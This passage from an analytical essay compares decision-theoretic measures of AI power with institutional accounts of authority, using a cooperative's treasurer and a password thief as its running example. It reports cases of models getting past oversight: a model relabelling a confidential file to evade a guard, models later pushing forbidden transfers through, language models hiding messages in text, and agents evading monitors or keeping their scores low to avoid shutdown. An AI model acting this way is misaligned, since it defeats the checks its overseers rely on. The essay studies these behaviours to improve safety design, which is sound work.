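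Consent also requires someone who could have refused. Pitt's agents vote by a formula that combines the pool level with a greed parameter, and the fairness experiments compute the agents' satisfaction from coefficients that the designer chose. Compliant agents preferred one method, which shows that it suits agents with those preferences. At most, these simulations model descriptive legitimacy. To establish whether a real system has descriptive legitimacy, a researcher would have to find out what its users think of it.

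Software agents' votes can do more to make a rule legitimate when the agents act for people. If each of the cooperative's seven members instructs an agent to vote for her, the agent exercises her power, and a rule the agents adopt has whatever support the members gave it. But the members would have to know what their agents were deciding and be able to overrule them. An agent may have a valid mandate to vote on hundreds of rule changes a day even if its owner has no opinion on any of them.

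Leaving out recognition also makes self-government look easier than it is. Pitt and colleagues treat this principle as satisfied because their model contains nobody who could interfere. A real institution of software agents runs on a server whose operator can reverse a vote, change the list of permitted methods or shut the program down. Members can govern themselves only as far as the operator lets them. They could demand a contract that limits the operator's powers, but a court would have to enforce it under rules that the agents did not write.

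## What would institutional power add to decision-theoretic measures of power?

Whoever runs the server where agents vote can reverse any vote, whatever the members' rules say. Some AI safety researchers measure this kind of power by modelling an agent's surroundings as states and actions and computing how much the agent can achieve from each state. The computation doesn't use institutional rules, so it applies equally to an elected officer, a burglar and a robot.

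### Measuring what an agent can do

The best-known measure is POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define for a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function R gives each state a value. Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy collects from state s. Since one reward function represents only one goal, Turner and colleagues average over a distribution of them:

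POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, it takes the better one, and its POWER is 2/3. With n such states, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

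The other well-known measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 and which involves no goals at all. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. If A is the action and S′ the later state, this is

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the later state, and p(a) is any way of choosing actions at random. An agent whose actions do nothing has 0 bits, and an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains. The measure concerns potential influence. An agent can have high empowerment and never use it.

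Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a third number, specifically for human power. They want AI agents to protect and increase it. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate the probability V(g) that she would reach it if she tried, and compute

W = log₂ X, where X is the sum of V(g)² over all goals

The measure allows exponents other than 2, but the recommended ones are above 1, so that reliable options count for more than gambles. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

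### The treasurer and the thief

Suppose the cooperative's account holds 600 euros. The elected treasurer can send the money to the miller, the landlord or the thief's cousin, and whoever receives it keeps it permanently. The thief, who has her password, can do the same. Each needs to send one order.

Both can choose among three lasting outcomes, so both have a POWER of 3/4 for any γ. They also have the same empowerment, log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits), and the same human power.

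If the bank learns to recognise the thief's orders, which are void under the cooperative's rules, and refunds them at once, all his orders lead to the same state, in which the cooperative has its money back. The table also includes a bank that catches half of his orders at random. The treasurer's values are those in the first row in every case.

| What the bank does with the thief's orders | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Human power (bits) |
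|---|---|---|---|
| Carries them all out | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Refunds half of them | 0.625 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Refunds all of them | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The thief's POWER stays at 0.5 even when he can achieve nothing, because any outcome half satisfies an average goal. His human power falls to 0 when the bank catches only half his orders. He can then get each of the four outcomes, including the refund, with probability 1/2. The measure favors reliability by squaring these probabilities, and the four squares of 1/4 sum to 1, whose logarithm is 0.

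These calculations don't include whether a person has an election certificate. The thief's numbers fall only because the bank acts on the rules. If a corrupt employee refunded the treasurer's orders and carried out the thief's, the treasurer and the thief would swap numbers. The measures therefore reflect how the bank enforces the rules, but not who is entitled to give orders.

Both measures also depend on how long the refund takes. If it takes a day, the thief's POWER is 0.75 − 0.25γ, or 0.525 when γ is 0.9, because he enjoys the outcome he chose for one step. His empowerment depends on which version of the measure we use. Two steps ahead, the money is back in the account whatever he did, so the version that counts only final states gives 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human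 Power*, count whole trajectories. His three choices lead to three different trajectories, so their version still gives him 1.58 bits.

The human power metric gives a stranger result when a robot has to weigh several people's power. Heitzig and Potham's group score rises as the sum of 1/X over everybody falls, which makes the robot averse to inequality. Suppose the treasurer and the thief send orders at the same moment, and the bank carries out whichever arrives first, with equal odds for each. Each wants the money in one of the three places, and the robot does not know which.

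- If both have access, each gets the desired outcome with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. X is then 4/3 for each, and the sum of 1/X is 1.5.
- If the bank blocks the thief, X is 3 for the treasurer. The thief gets what he wants only by luck, with probability 1/3, so his X is 1/3. The sum of 1/X is 3.33.

On this calculation the robot should leave the thief his access, and blocking the treasurer would be just as bad as blocking him. Counting the other six members does not change the comparison, because in either case the money goes where any one of them wants it only by luck. The comparison might change if the treasurer followed the members' wishes, as she is supposed to. Inequality aversion is a sensible safeguard among people with equal claims, and Heitzig and Potham chose it so that a robot would not concentrate power among a few people. They deliberately keep most questions of meaning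 out of the metric. Social norms affect it only through the model of how people behave, so a norm against using other people's passwords would count only if it made the thief less likely to use one.

### Writing offices into the state

A defender of these measures can reply that a state may contain any fact, including institutional ones. The modeller could add to the state who is treasurer and whether each payment is valid. "The miller has been paid" and "the miller holds money that the cooperative never paid him" would then be different states, and the modeller could distinguish the treasurer from the thief.

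The treasurer and the thief would still get the same score. There are now six lasting outcomes, three valid and three void. The treasurer can reach the valid ones and the thief the void ones, so each still has a POWER of 0.75 and an empowerment of 1.58 bits. A reward distribution that treats all outcomes alike doesn't distinguish valid ones from void ones. Turner and colleagues build this symmetry into their theorems by counting how many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour one position over another. For every reward function that favours valid payments, a shuffled one favours void payments equally.

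An office raises both measures when it gives its holder more options. If the treasurer could also resign or permanently appoint a deputy, she would have five lasting outcomes, a POWER of 0.83 and an empowerment of 2.32 bits. But a thief who could forge five different entries in the minutes would have the same POWER and empowerment.

Adding institutional facts can also inflate these measures. A clerk who may file one document under any of 1,000 reference numbers has a POWER of 0.999 and an empowerment of almost 10 bits, far more than the treasurer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for empowerment. In one of their examples, a person has three steps to pursue one of four goals. One interface lets her reach any of the four and gives her 3.70 bits of empowerment. Another blocks all four but lets her flip seven irrelevant switches and gives her 9 bits, so a robot that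 maximised her empowerment would choose the second interface.

The modeller could instead change the reward distribution so that void outcomes always have a reward of 0. The treasurer's POWER then stays at 0.75 and the thief's falls from 0.75 to 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution, and that one which rewards only being shut down gives the shutdown state the most POWER. However, this change makes the measure worse at finding dangerous agents, because the thief can still empty the account and does not care whether his transfers are valid. Anyone deciding whether to change the password needs to know the thief's POWER under the original distribution.

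### What "power" means in arguments about power-seeking

The symmetry between outcomes makes more sense given what the measures are for. Many arguments about AI risk include the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek power, because power would help them achieve it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to make this claim precise. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. He argues that if we want to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals, our measure of its power should not depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about.

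On one of his definitions, a position confers at least as much power as another if its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's. The treasurer and the thief then have equal power, whether or not the state includes validity. If the bank refunds all the thief's orders, the treasurer has more. An agent with randomly generated goals would then prefer her position with probability 3/4, because its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes, provided it never values two outcomes equally. Without the refunds, such an agent has no reason to prefer being elected to stealing a password, which is a fair description of an agent whose goals we know nothing about.

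Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses two positions that fit an institution well. Suppose the cooperative must choose one of four suppliers. One officer can strike a supplier off the list, and the members then draw lots among the other three. Another officer can raise one supplier's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

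| The agent's goal | Value of the first office | Value of the second office |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one particular supplier | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one particular supplier | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which office is more attractive depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Tarsney argues that rankings by power are more informative when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive.

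He leaves open when one agent's power reduces another's. In his example, several friends order a pizza together, and each would accept whatever any of the others suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Institutional rules, however, often make power exclusive. If the cooperative can have only one treasurer, electing somebody else takes the power from the current one, even if both know the password.

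*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) is more sceptical. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Seeking POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense just means seeking a better position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could do that to save the whales.

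He also objects to drawing conclusions about an agent from shuffled versions of its values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference, even though a single shuffle would produce it. The number of options also depends on how a modeller divides up the states. If the single shutdown state were replaced with a large network of states in which the agent could only count sheep, the same theorems would imply that most reward functions favour going there.

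Neither Thorstad's nor Tarsney's definition of power depends on whether the agent is entitled to it. But entitlement could matter in Thorstad's bank example, because an agent that values the rule of law will treat the treasurer's position and the thief's differently, even though they offer the same options. Tarsney anticipates this objection, arguing that if we are really ignorant of an agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. They disagree about how much we can learn about an agent's goals from its training. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everybody tumours for research. This is some evidence that language models do not have arbitrary goals, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with a working password.

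### Indices for workflows

Researchers who know the theory of institutional power have also tried to put numbers on agents' positions. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, model a workflow as a Petri net and list which agents can carry out each step. They compare four indices:

- Usability is an agent's average share of the steps in a run, where agents who can all do the same step divide it equally.
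- The gatekeeper index counts the steps that nobody can reach without first passing through a step the agent can do.
- The Shapley–Shubik index imagines the agents joining a coalition in random order, and gives the probability that this agent is the one who makes the coalition able to finish the workflow.
- The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions that can finish only if this agent joins, here as a share of all such cases.

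In their "bottleneck" case, three agents can each do the first two steps of a sequence, but only agent 1 can do the last. In their "skewed" fork-join case, the work splits into two parallel branches that later rejoin. All three agents can do the first and last steps, but agents 1 and 2 share one branch and only agent 3 can do the other.

| Index | Bottleneck: agents 1, 2, 3 | Skewed fork-join: agents 1, 2, 3 |
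|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.407, 0.296, 0.296 | 0.299, 0.299, 0.403 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1, 0, 0 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 |
| Banzhaf | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

The gatekeeper index does not show the concentration of power in either case. The two voting indices do, but the time needed to compute them grows exponentially with the number of agents. The indices differ even more for a table football team with one defender, one midfielder and one attacker. Usability gives the defender 0.611 and the attacker 0.111, because every attack starts with the defender, while Shapley–Shubik gives each player a third.

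The bottleneck case resembles a payment in the cooperative, where any member can log and check an invoice but only the treasurer can sign. Her Shapley–Shubik index is 1. If a thief with her password is also counted as able to do every step, the treasurer and the thief each have an index of 0.5.

Marino and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They distinguish institutional from operational power but measure only operational power "for simplicity". They say that reducing one to the other is a common simplification that fails to separate material from institutional aspects. They suggest that Petri nets could also represent institutional power if modellers treat it as a way of causing symbolic results.

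### Labels on transitions

An institutional layer could add two kinds of information to any of these models. The first is a label on each transition showing whether it would be valid or void if a given agent performed it at that moment. The label has to depend on the agent because a payment order that is valid from the treasurer is void from a thief. The second is a record of who conferred each power, when, and under which rule.

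With the labels, a program can compute every measure twice, once over what the agent can do and once over what the rules would recognise if the agent did it. The table gives both results for empowerment, in the case where the bank carries out every order it receives with the right password.

| Person | Bits, from ability | Bits, from institutional power |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | 1.58 | 1.58 |
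| Thief with her password | 1.58 | 0 |
| Treasurer who has lost her password | 0 | 1.58 |
| Ordinary member | 0 | 0 |

A governed net already flags the mismatches in the second and third rows, but does not measure their size. A program could use the size to rank the mismatches in a large system, so that people look at the largest first. But the ranking would count options, not stakes. A thief who can empty the account or leave it alone has only 1 bit, while a trespasser who can choose among eight colour schemes for the website has 3. The designer would have to weight outcomes by how much they matter, which requires someone's judgment.

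A complete model needs a third label for permission, because the treasurer's order for 1,400 euros is valid but forbidden.

The record of who conferred each power can help us trace how an agent came to have so much of it. Suppose a purchasing agent can suddenly place orders of any size. The record might show that the members voted for this, that a deputy raised the limit, or that the agent itself proposed the rule that let the deputy raise it. The labels alone would be the same in all three cases. However, the record, like any chain of valid acts, cannot settle whether the arrangement is justified.

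### Constraint, penalty or report

Designers could use this information in at least three ways. They could forbid an agent from performing void transitions, penalize void power more heavily than valid power in the agent's objective, or compute both numbers and show them to people without changing the agent's objective.

A constraint would stop an agent that respects it from using the thief's password, but not from persuading the members to elect it treasurer in January, chair in March and gatekeeper in May. Every step would be valid, and by June the agent could control the money, the ballots and the membership. The agent could also propose a rule that whoever logs in with the password counts as the treasurer. If the members adopted it, everything the thief can do would immediately become valid, although his abilities would not have changed. The constraint also takes the existing rules as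 given, so in a regime that lets owners sell people, it would forbid the agent to help anyone escape if the regime treated such help as void.

A penalty has the same loopholes and adds an incentive to use them. Suppose the designer penalizes an agent 10 points for each bit of void empowerment it gains and 1 point for each bit of valid empowerment. The penalty for access to the account is then about 16 points by theft and 1.6 by election. An agent that expects to gain 5 points from the access will not steal the password, but it will run for office. An agent that expects to gain 20 points but cannot get elected may steal the password and accept the penalty. It would also put up to about 14 points' worth of effort into having the stolen access declared valid, because the new label would reduce the penalty by that much. Penalizing both kinds of power equally removes the incentive to change the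 label, but then the label has no effect on the penalty. DeepSeek's model exploited a label of this kind when it relabelled a confidential file to get past a guard.

A separate report gives the agent no direct reason to change the labels, as long as nobody trains or selects agents based on it. Readers can notice that one agent holds three offices, even though it acquired all of them properly. But the report helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it. Once people shut agents down because of their scores, an agent that wants to keep running has a reason to keep its score low, and the report starts to work like a penalty.

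| Use of the labels | An agent that collects offices lawfully | An agent that gets the rules rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on void acts | Complies | Complies once the new rule is in force |
| Higher price for void power | Pays the lower price | Pays the lower price from then on |
| Separate report | Appears with a growing total of valid power | Appears, if the report also lists rule changes and who proposed them |

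One defence against rewritten rules is to fix a baseline, such as the cooperative's rules on 1 January, and label every act as valid or void under both the baseline and the current rules. The thief's orders would then be valid under the current rules but void under the baseline. So would the orders of an honest second treasurer, if the members had created her post by a proper vote in February. The program can list both cases, but the members have to decide which change they meant to make.

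To limit lawful accumulation of power, designers need the decision-theoretic measure. They could cap an agent's total power, counting both valid and void actions, and require a new vote by the members before the agent exceeds the cap. Relabelling actions as valid or void would not get round the cap, because it counts both. But it would restrict a good treasurer as much as a bad one, and an agent might still win the vote by persuasion.

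## Why has this work rarely met AI safety research on power-seeking?

A cap on an agent's total power would draw on two fields, because somebody has to measure the power and the members have to vote on raising the cap. Researchers in these fields have mostly worked separately. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter they have since rewritten to cover agents built on language models, say that today's agent systems reflect surprisingly little of the research on multi-agent and normative systems. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that developers may come to understand decades of earlier work only shallowly, or abandon it. Both complaints come from multi-agent systems researchers and concern agent engineering in general more than power-seeking.

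### What the reference lists show

*Institutional AI*, the paper by Pierucci and colleagues that sets out the theory behind the Cournot experiment, cites 101 works. For the argument that capable agents will seek power, it cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on basic AI drives, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. For ways to govern agents, it cites ISLANDER, AMELI, MOISE+ and OperA. It cites nothing by Jones, Sergot or Artikis, so its references cover both fields but not the logic of institutional power.

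X cites a 2006 introduction to normative multi-agent systems by Boella, van der Torre and Harko Verhagen, and a 2012 paper on open systems by Mark d'Inverno and colleagues, several of whom designed electronic institutions. It also cites AI safety research on written constitutions and prompt injection, but it cites none of the four works on power-seeking and, again, nothing by Jones, Sergot or Artikis.

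Two reference lists are a very small sample. Both come from 2026 papers that try to connect AI safety with institutions, so they are more likely than most to cite both fields. The lists also cannot show whether Turner, Carlsmith or others who developed the power-seeking argument had read the logicians. The claim that the fields have rarely met is therefore plausible but not well measured. The best evidence for it in these lists is that even papers connecting AI safety with institutions did not cite Jones and Sergot.

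### Possible reasons for the separation

The two groups seem to publish in different places. ISLANDER, AMELI and MOISE+ all appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents that Bădică and colleagues name among their field's main venues. The works on power-seeking that *Institutional AI* cites are a paper from a conference on artificial general intelligence, a book and two preprints. The idea that separate venues kept the fields apart is an inference, since none of these researchers says so. It would explain why a researcher might not come across the other group's work, but not why she wouldn't search for it.

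Outsiders may also have had little reason to look for this work. Boer and Sileno concede that multi-agent research produced few systems of practical value and had its greatest success indirectly, in simulations of societies. Bădică and colleagues add that some of the field's software has not kept up with current engineering standards, and recall a failed attempt to standardise how agents communicate. These researchers are criticising their own field, which makes their claims more credible than complaints about outsiders' ignorance.

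Learned agents widened the gap. Classic systems state a norm as a formula, for example that an agent who enters a park is obliged to pay a fee. A language model gets its norms from its prompt and training, and Bădică and colleagues think it is practically impossible to know what "harm" or "privacy" means to it. Researchers who study what networks learn in training may well have seen little use for formulas that the networks do not contain. This is an inference, and the lack of a formula inside the network would be a poor reason to ignore counts-as rules, which were never meant to be inside the agent. The treasurer's signature counts as a payment whether the treasurer is a person, a hand-written program or a neural network.

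Another difference is that in most normative multi-agent systems, an agent can overspend or refuse to pay, but it cannot access the program that determines what counts as a payment. The dangerous behaviours that Pierucci and colleagues take from Carlsmith include hacking, deception and resisting shutdown, and an agent that hacks the program does not need to break its rules. No source gives this as the reason the two fields have rarely met, but it fits what the models include and leave out. A partial exception is Kurka and colleagues' concern about members who rewrite a community's rules for their own benefit, which is a kind of power-seeking.

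The models also differ in how many parties they contain. Turner and colleagues model one agent and treat everyone else as part of its environment, while a Hohfeldian power always involves another party with the corresponding liability. Boer and Sileno try to connect the two views by treating the environment as the other party, matching an agent's abilities with powers and its commitments with duties. The comparison helps, but an environment's response to an action does not depend on the agent's title; for example, a lock opens for whoever has the key.

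However, institutional power requires only one agent and one overseer. If the cooperative's purchasing agent receives the message "stop all orders", whether the message counts as an instruction to stop depends on whether the treasurer or the miller sent it. Researchers who want agents to accept shutdown therefore face a counts-as question even if they study only one agent, so the focus on single agents does not fully explain why they would have no use for the older work.

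### Did the act occur?

A counts-as rule can only give an act its effect if somebody establishes that the act took place. Classic agents made this easier by labelling their messages. In the agent communication language FIPA-ACL, for example, each message has a field for its type, such as "request". Language-model agents write ordinary sentences, and the receiver has to work out their purpose. If the purchasing agent writes to the miller, "We could take forty sacks on Friday", it may have placed an order or only described the space in the storeroom.

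Agents may also hide their acts. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which language models tried to conceal messages inside harmless-looking text, and GPT-4 often succeeded. Monitoring an agent with a similar model may not help much. Boer and Sileno argue that a checker using the same model and information as the agent will tend to defend the agent's work. They cite a finding by Xu, Li and Jiang that job candidates who wrote their CVs with the recruiter's language model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist, regardless of qualifications.

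Detection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to govern capable agents with institutional rules. It is a weaker explanation of why the fields stayed apart, because the decision-theoretic measures also assume that the modeller knows which state the agent is in and what it can do there.

### What the newer papers borrow

*Institutional AI* uses the power-seeking argument as a reason to stop relying on an agent's values. Pierucci and colleagues assume that an agent may have any goals, including a preference for deception, and try to make it in the agent's interest to comply. Their governance graph gives each agent a status, and a function for each status assigns 1 to the actions the agent may still take and 0 to the rest. If the treasurer is suspended and signing has the value 0, that 0 could mean that she cannot send an order, that she is forbidden to send one, or that any order she sends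 would be void.

They also borrow Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's grammar of institutions, in which a rule is a norm with an "or else" attached. A prompt that forbids collusion is only a norm in this sense, while the graph adds the penalty. The borrowed framework therefore keeps sanctions and restrictions on action, but it keeps institutional power mainly for the enforcers. When the Controller moves a firm from "active" to "fined", the move counts as a fine because the manifest declares it. The firms have a liability to be fined, but the graph gives them no powers of their own, such as the power to appoint a deputy or make a contract.

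X comes closer to the older idea without naming it, calling an approval an "authority-changing event". In Jones and Sergot's terms, an approval counts as lifting the ban on sending the file to Beta, but relabelling the file does not. However, the experiment simply makes approval available, so it doesn't test who has the power to approve or what happens if somebody else tries.

Bădică and colleagues describe norms as obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which either special monitors or the agents themselves enforce with sanctions. They don't discuss institutional power, but two other ideas they preserve would help to represent it. One is the theory of speech acts, introduced by J. L. Austin and refined by Searle, according to which people can change the world by saying something. The other is the "artifact", a shared object that keeps its own state and rules, such as a document whose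 sections agents can lock. A register of office-holders could be an artifact. Most tools that language-model agents use are just functions that the agent can call, and Bădică and colleagues note that developers do not generally model them as lasting objects. Such a tool gives the agent an ability, but it gives the institution nowhere to record that the agent has become treasurer.

| Paper | What it keeps from the older work | Where institutional power appears |
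|---|---|---|
| *Institutional AI* | Public rules, monitoring, sanctions, restrictions on action | In the Controller's changes of status |
| X | A record of authority that a guard checks before each act | In events that lift a restriction |
| Bădică and colleagues | Obligations, permissions, prohibitions, sanctions, speech acts, artifacts | Not explicitly |
| Boer and Sileno | Hohfeld's powers, burdens of proof, appeals | Explicitly |

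Boer and Sileno are the exception because they come from the older field and already know its ideas. They treat the software around a language model, which runs its tool calls and stores its memory, as an electronic institution. Sileno and colleagues had objected that hard-coded constraints in access control blur the distinction between prohibiting an action and not granting the power to perform it, and Boer and Sileno extend this objection to agent software.

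### What explicit powers would make checkable

If a system records which powers each agent holds, a program can detect when an agent exceeds them. X's results partly support this. Without any rule, the models never sent the file to the other organisation when the internal route was worth as much as the external one, but they did so in 20.8 per cent of episodes when the internal route's value was at its lowest. The local guard, which trusted the file's current label, blocked a forbidden action in 32 episodes, but in 8 of them the model later got a forbidden transfer through. This never happened under the provenance guard. In a further test on difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made forbidden transfers under the local guard 25 per cent of the time, so the weakest models were not the only ones to exploit this gap.

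Roles can also distinguish acts that look the same. Boer and Sileno describe how Hugging Face, while defending itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, had to install a Chinese model because the guardrails on other models blocked the defensive work. A guardrail based only on the act cannot distinguish a break-in from a company testing its own servers. A rule based on who is acting, and on whose authority, could allow the company's test. It would need a reliable way to check the actor's identity and authority, because an attacker would also claim to work for Hugging Face.

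The older work also has more precise terms for capture than "gaining power". Boer and Sileno distinguish ten functions in a collective, including setting tasks, making rules, interpreting events, monitoring and keeping the register. If one agent both sets tasks and interprets the rules, it can choose interpretations that suit its tasks. Lawyers separate the executive from the judiciary for a similar reason. A designer who sees that a scheduling agent has also started to rule on complaints would have grounds to intervene before the agent broke any rule, even if its total number of options had hardly changed.

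Pierucci and colleagues also expect their approach to save effort. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs to check for harmful cooperation. They propose instead to verify the governance graph once, however many agents there are, and then track only each agent's status. The saving looks smaller when the aim is to prevent collusion, because a program that looks for firms changing their output in step has to compare the firms with one another, which brings back some of the pairwise work while the system is running.

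### How explicit powers could mislead

A rule system can give false assurance if a capable agent can evade its monitors. Suppose a firm gains 100 by colluding and the fine is 200. If the Oracle catches it 60 per cent of the time, the firm expects to lose 20 by colluding. If the firm can cut that chance to 10 per cent by spending 10 to stay just below the Oracle's thresholds, it expects to gain 70. The manifest is the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only the manifest would approve it in both. Pierucci and colleagues leave the search for such loopholes to future research, although they assume agents that would look for them.

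Checking acts one by one also misses harm that builds up across them. Boer and Sileno give the example of a denial-of-service attack, in which a program is allowed to send each request but together the requests bring down the server. They conclude that powers are too coarse to control outcomes, so institutions also need prohibitions. Strict checks can also stop agents wrongly. They estimate that if an agent passes its work through three models in a row, each with a guardrail that is right 90 per cent of the time, the guardrails could wrongly stop it up to about 30 per cent of the time.

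Publishing a limit can change what agents ask for. In another of X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and none could get more than 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and had a selfish objective, none asked for exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, and 7 in 256 did when they could see it. When the agents were told to maximise everyone's welfare, showing the limit raised the number from 2 to 16. Adding one sentence that asked them to request only what they needed reduced both figures to zero. The effect is small, but a purchasing agent with a published limit of 200 euros might similarly start to treat 200 euros as a normal order.

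Legal practice suggests that deciding in advance who has to prove what can partly address evasion. If the cooperative punishes agents for proven breaches, an agent that nobody observed counts as compliant. Releasing money only for proven compliance is safer when agents may be good at hiding, because an unobserved agent then counts as non-compliant. The purchasing agent would have to show a delivery note before the bank paid the miller. An agent that can hide a breach may also be able to forge a note, so the evidence should come from someone it does not control, such as the storekeeper.

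A designer could use the decision-theoretic measures to compute which agents can alter the register, the monitors or the rule program, by including these in the model. If the purchasing agent can edit the delivery records, its proofs are weak evidence, whatever powers the rules give it. The calculation covers only the routes that the designer has thought to include.
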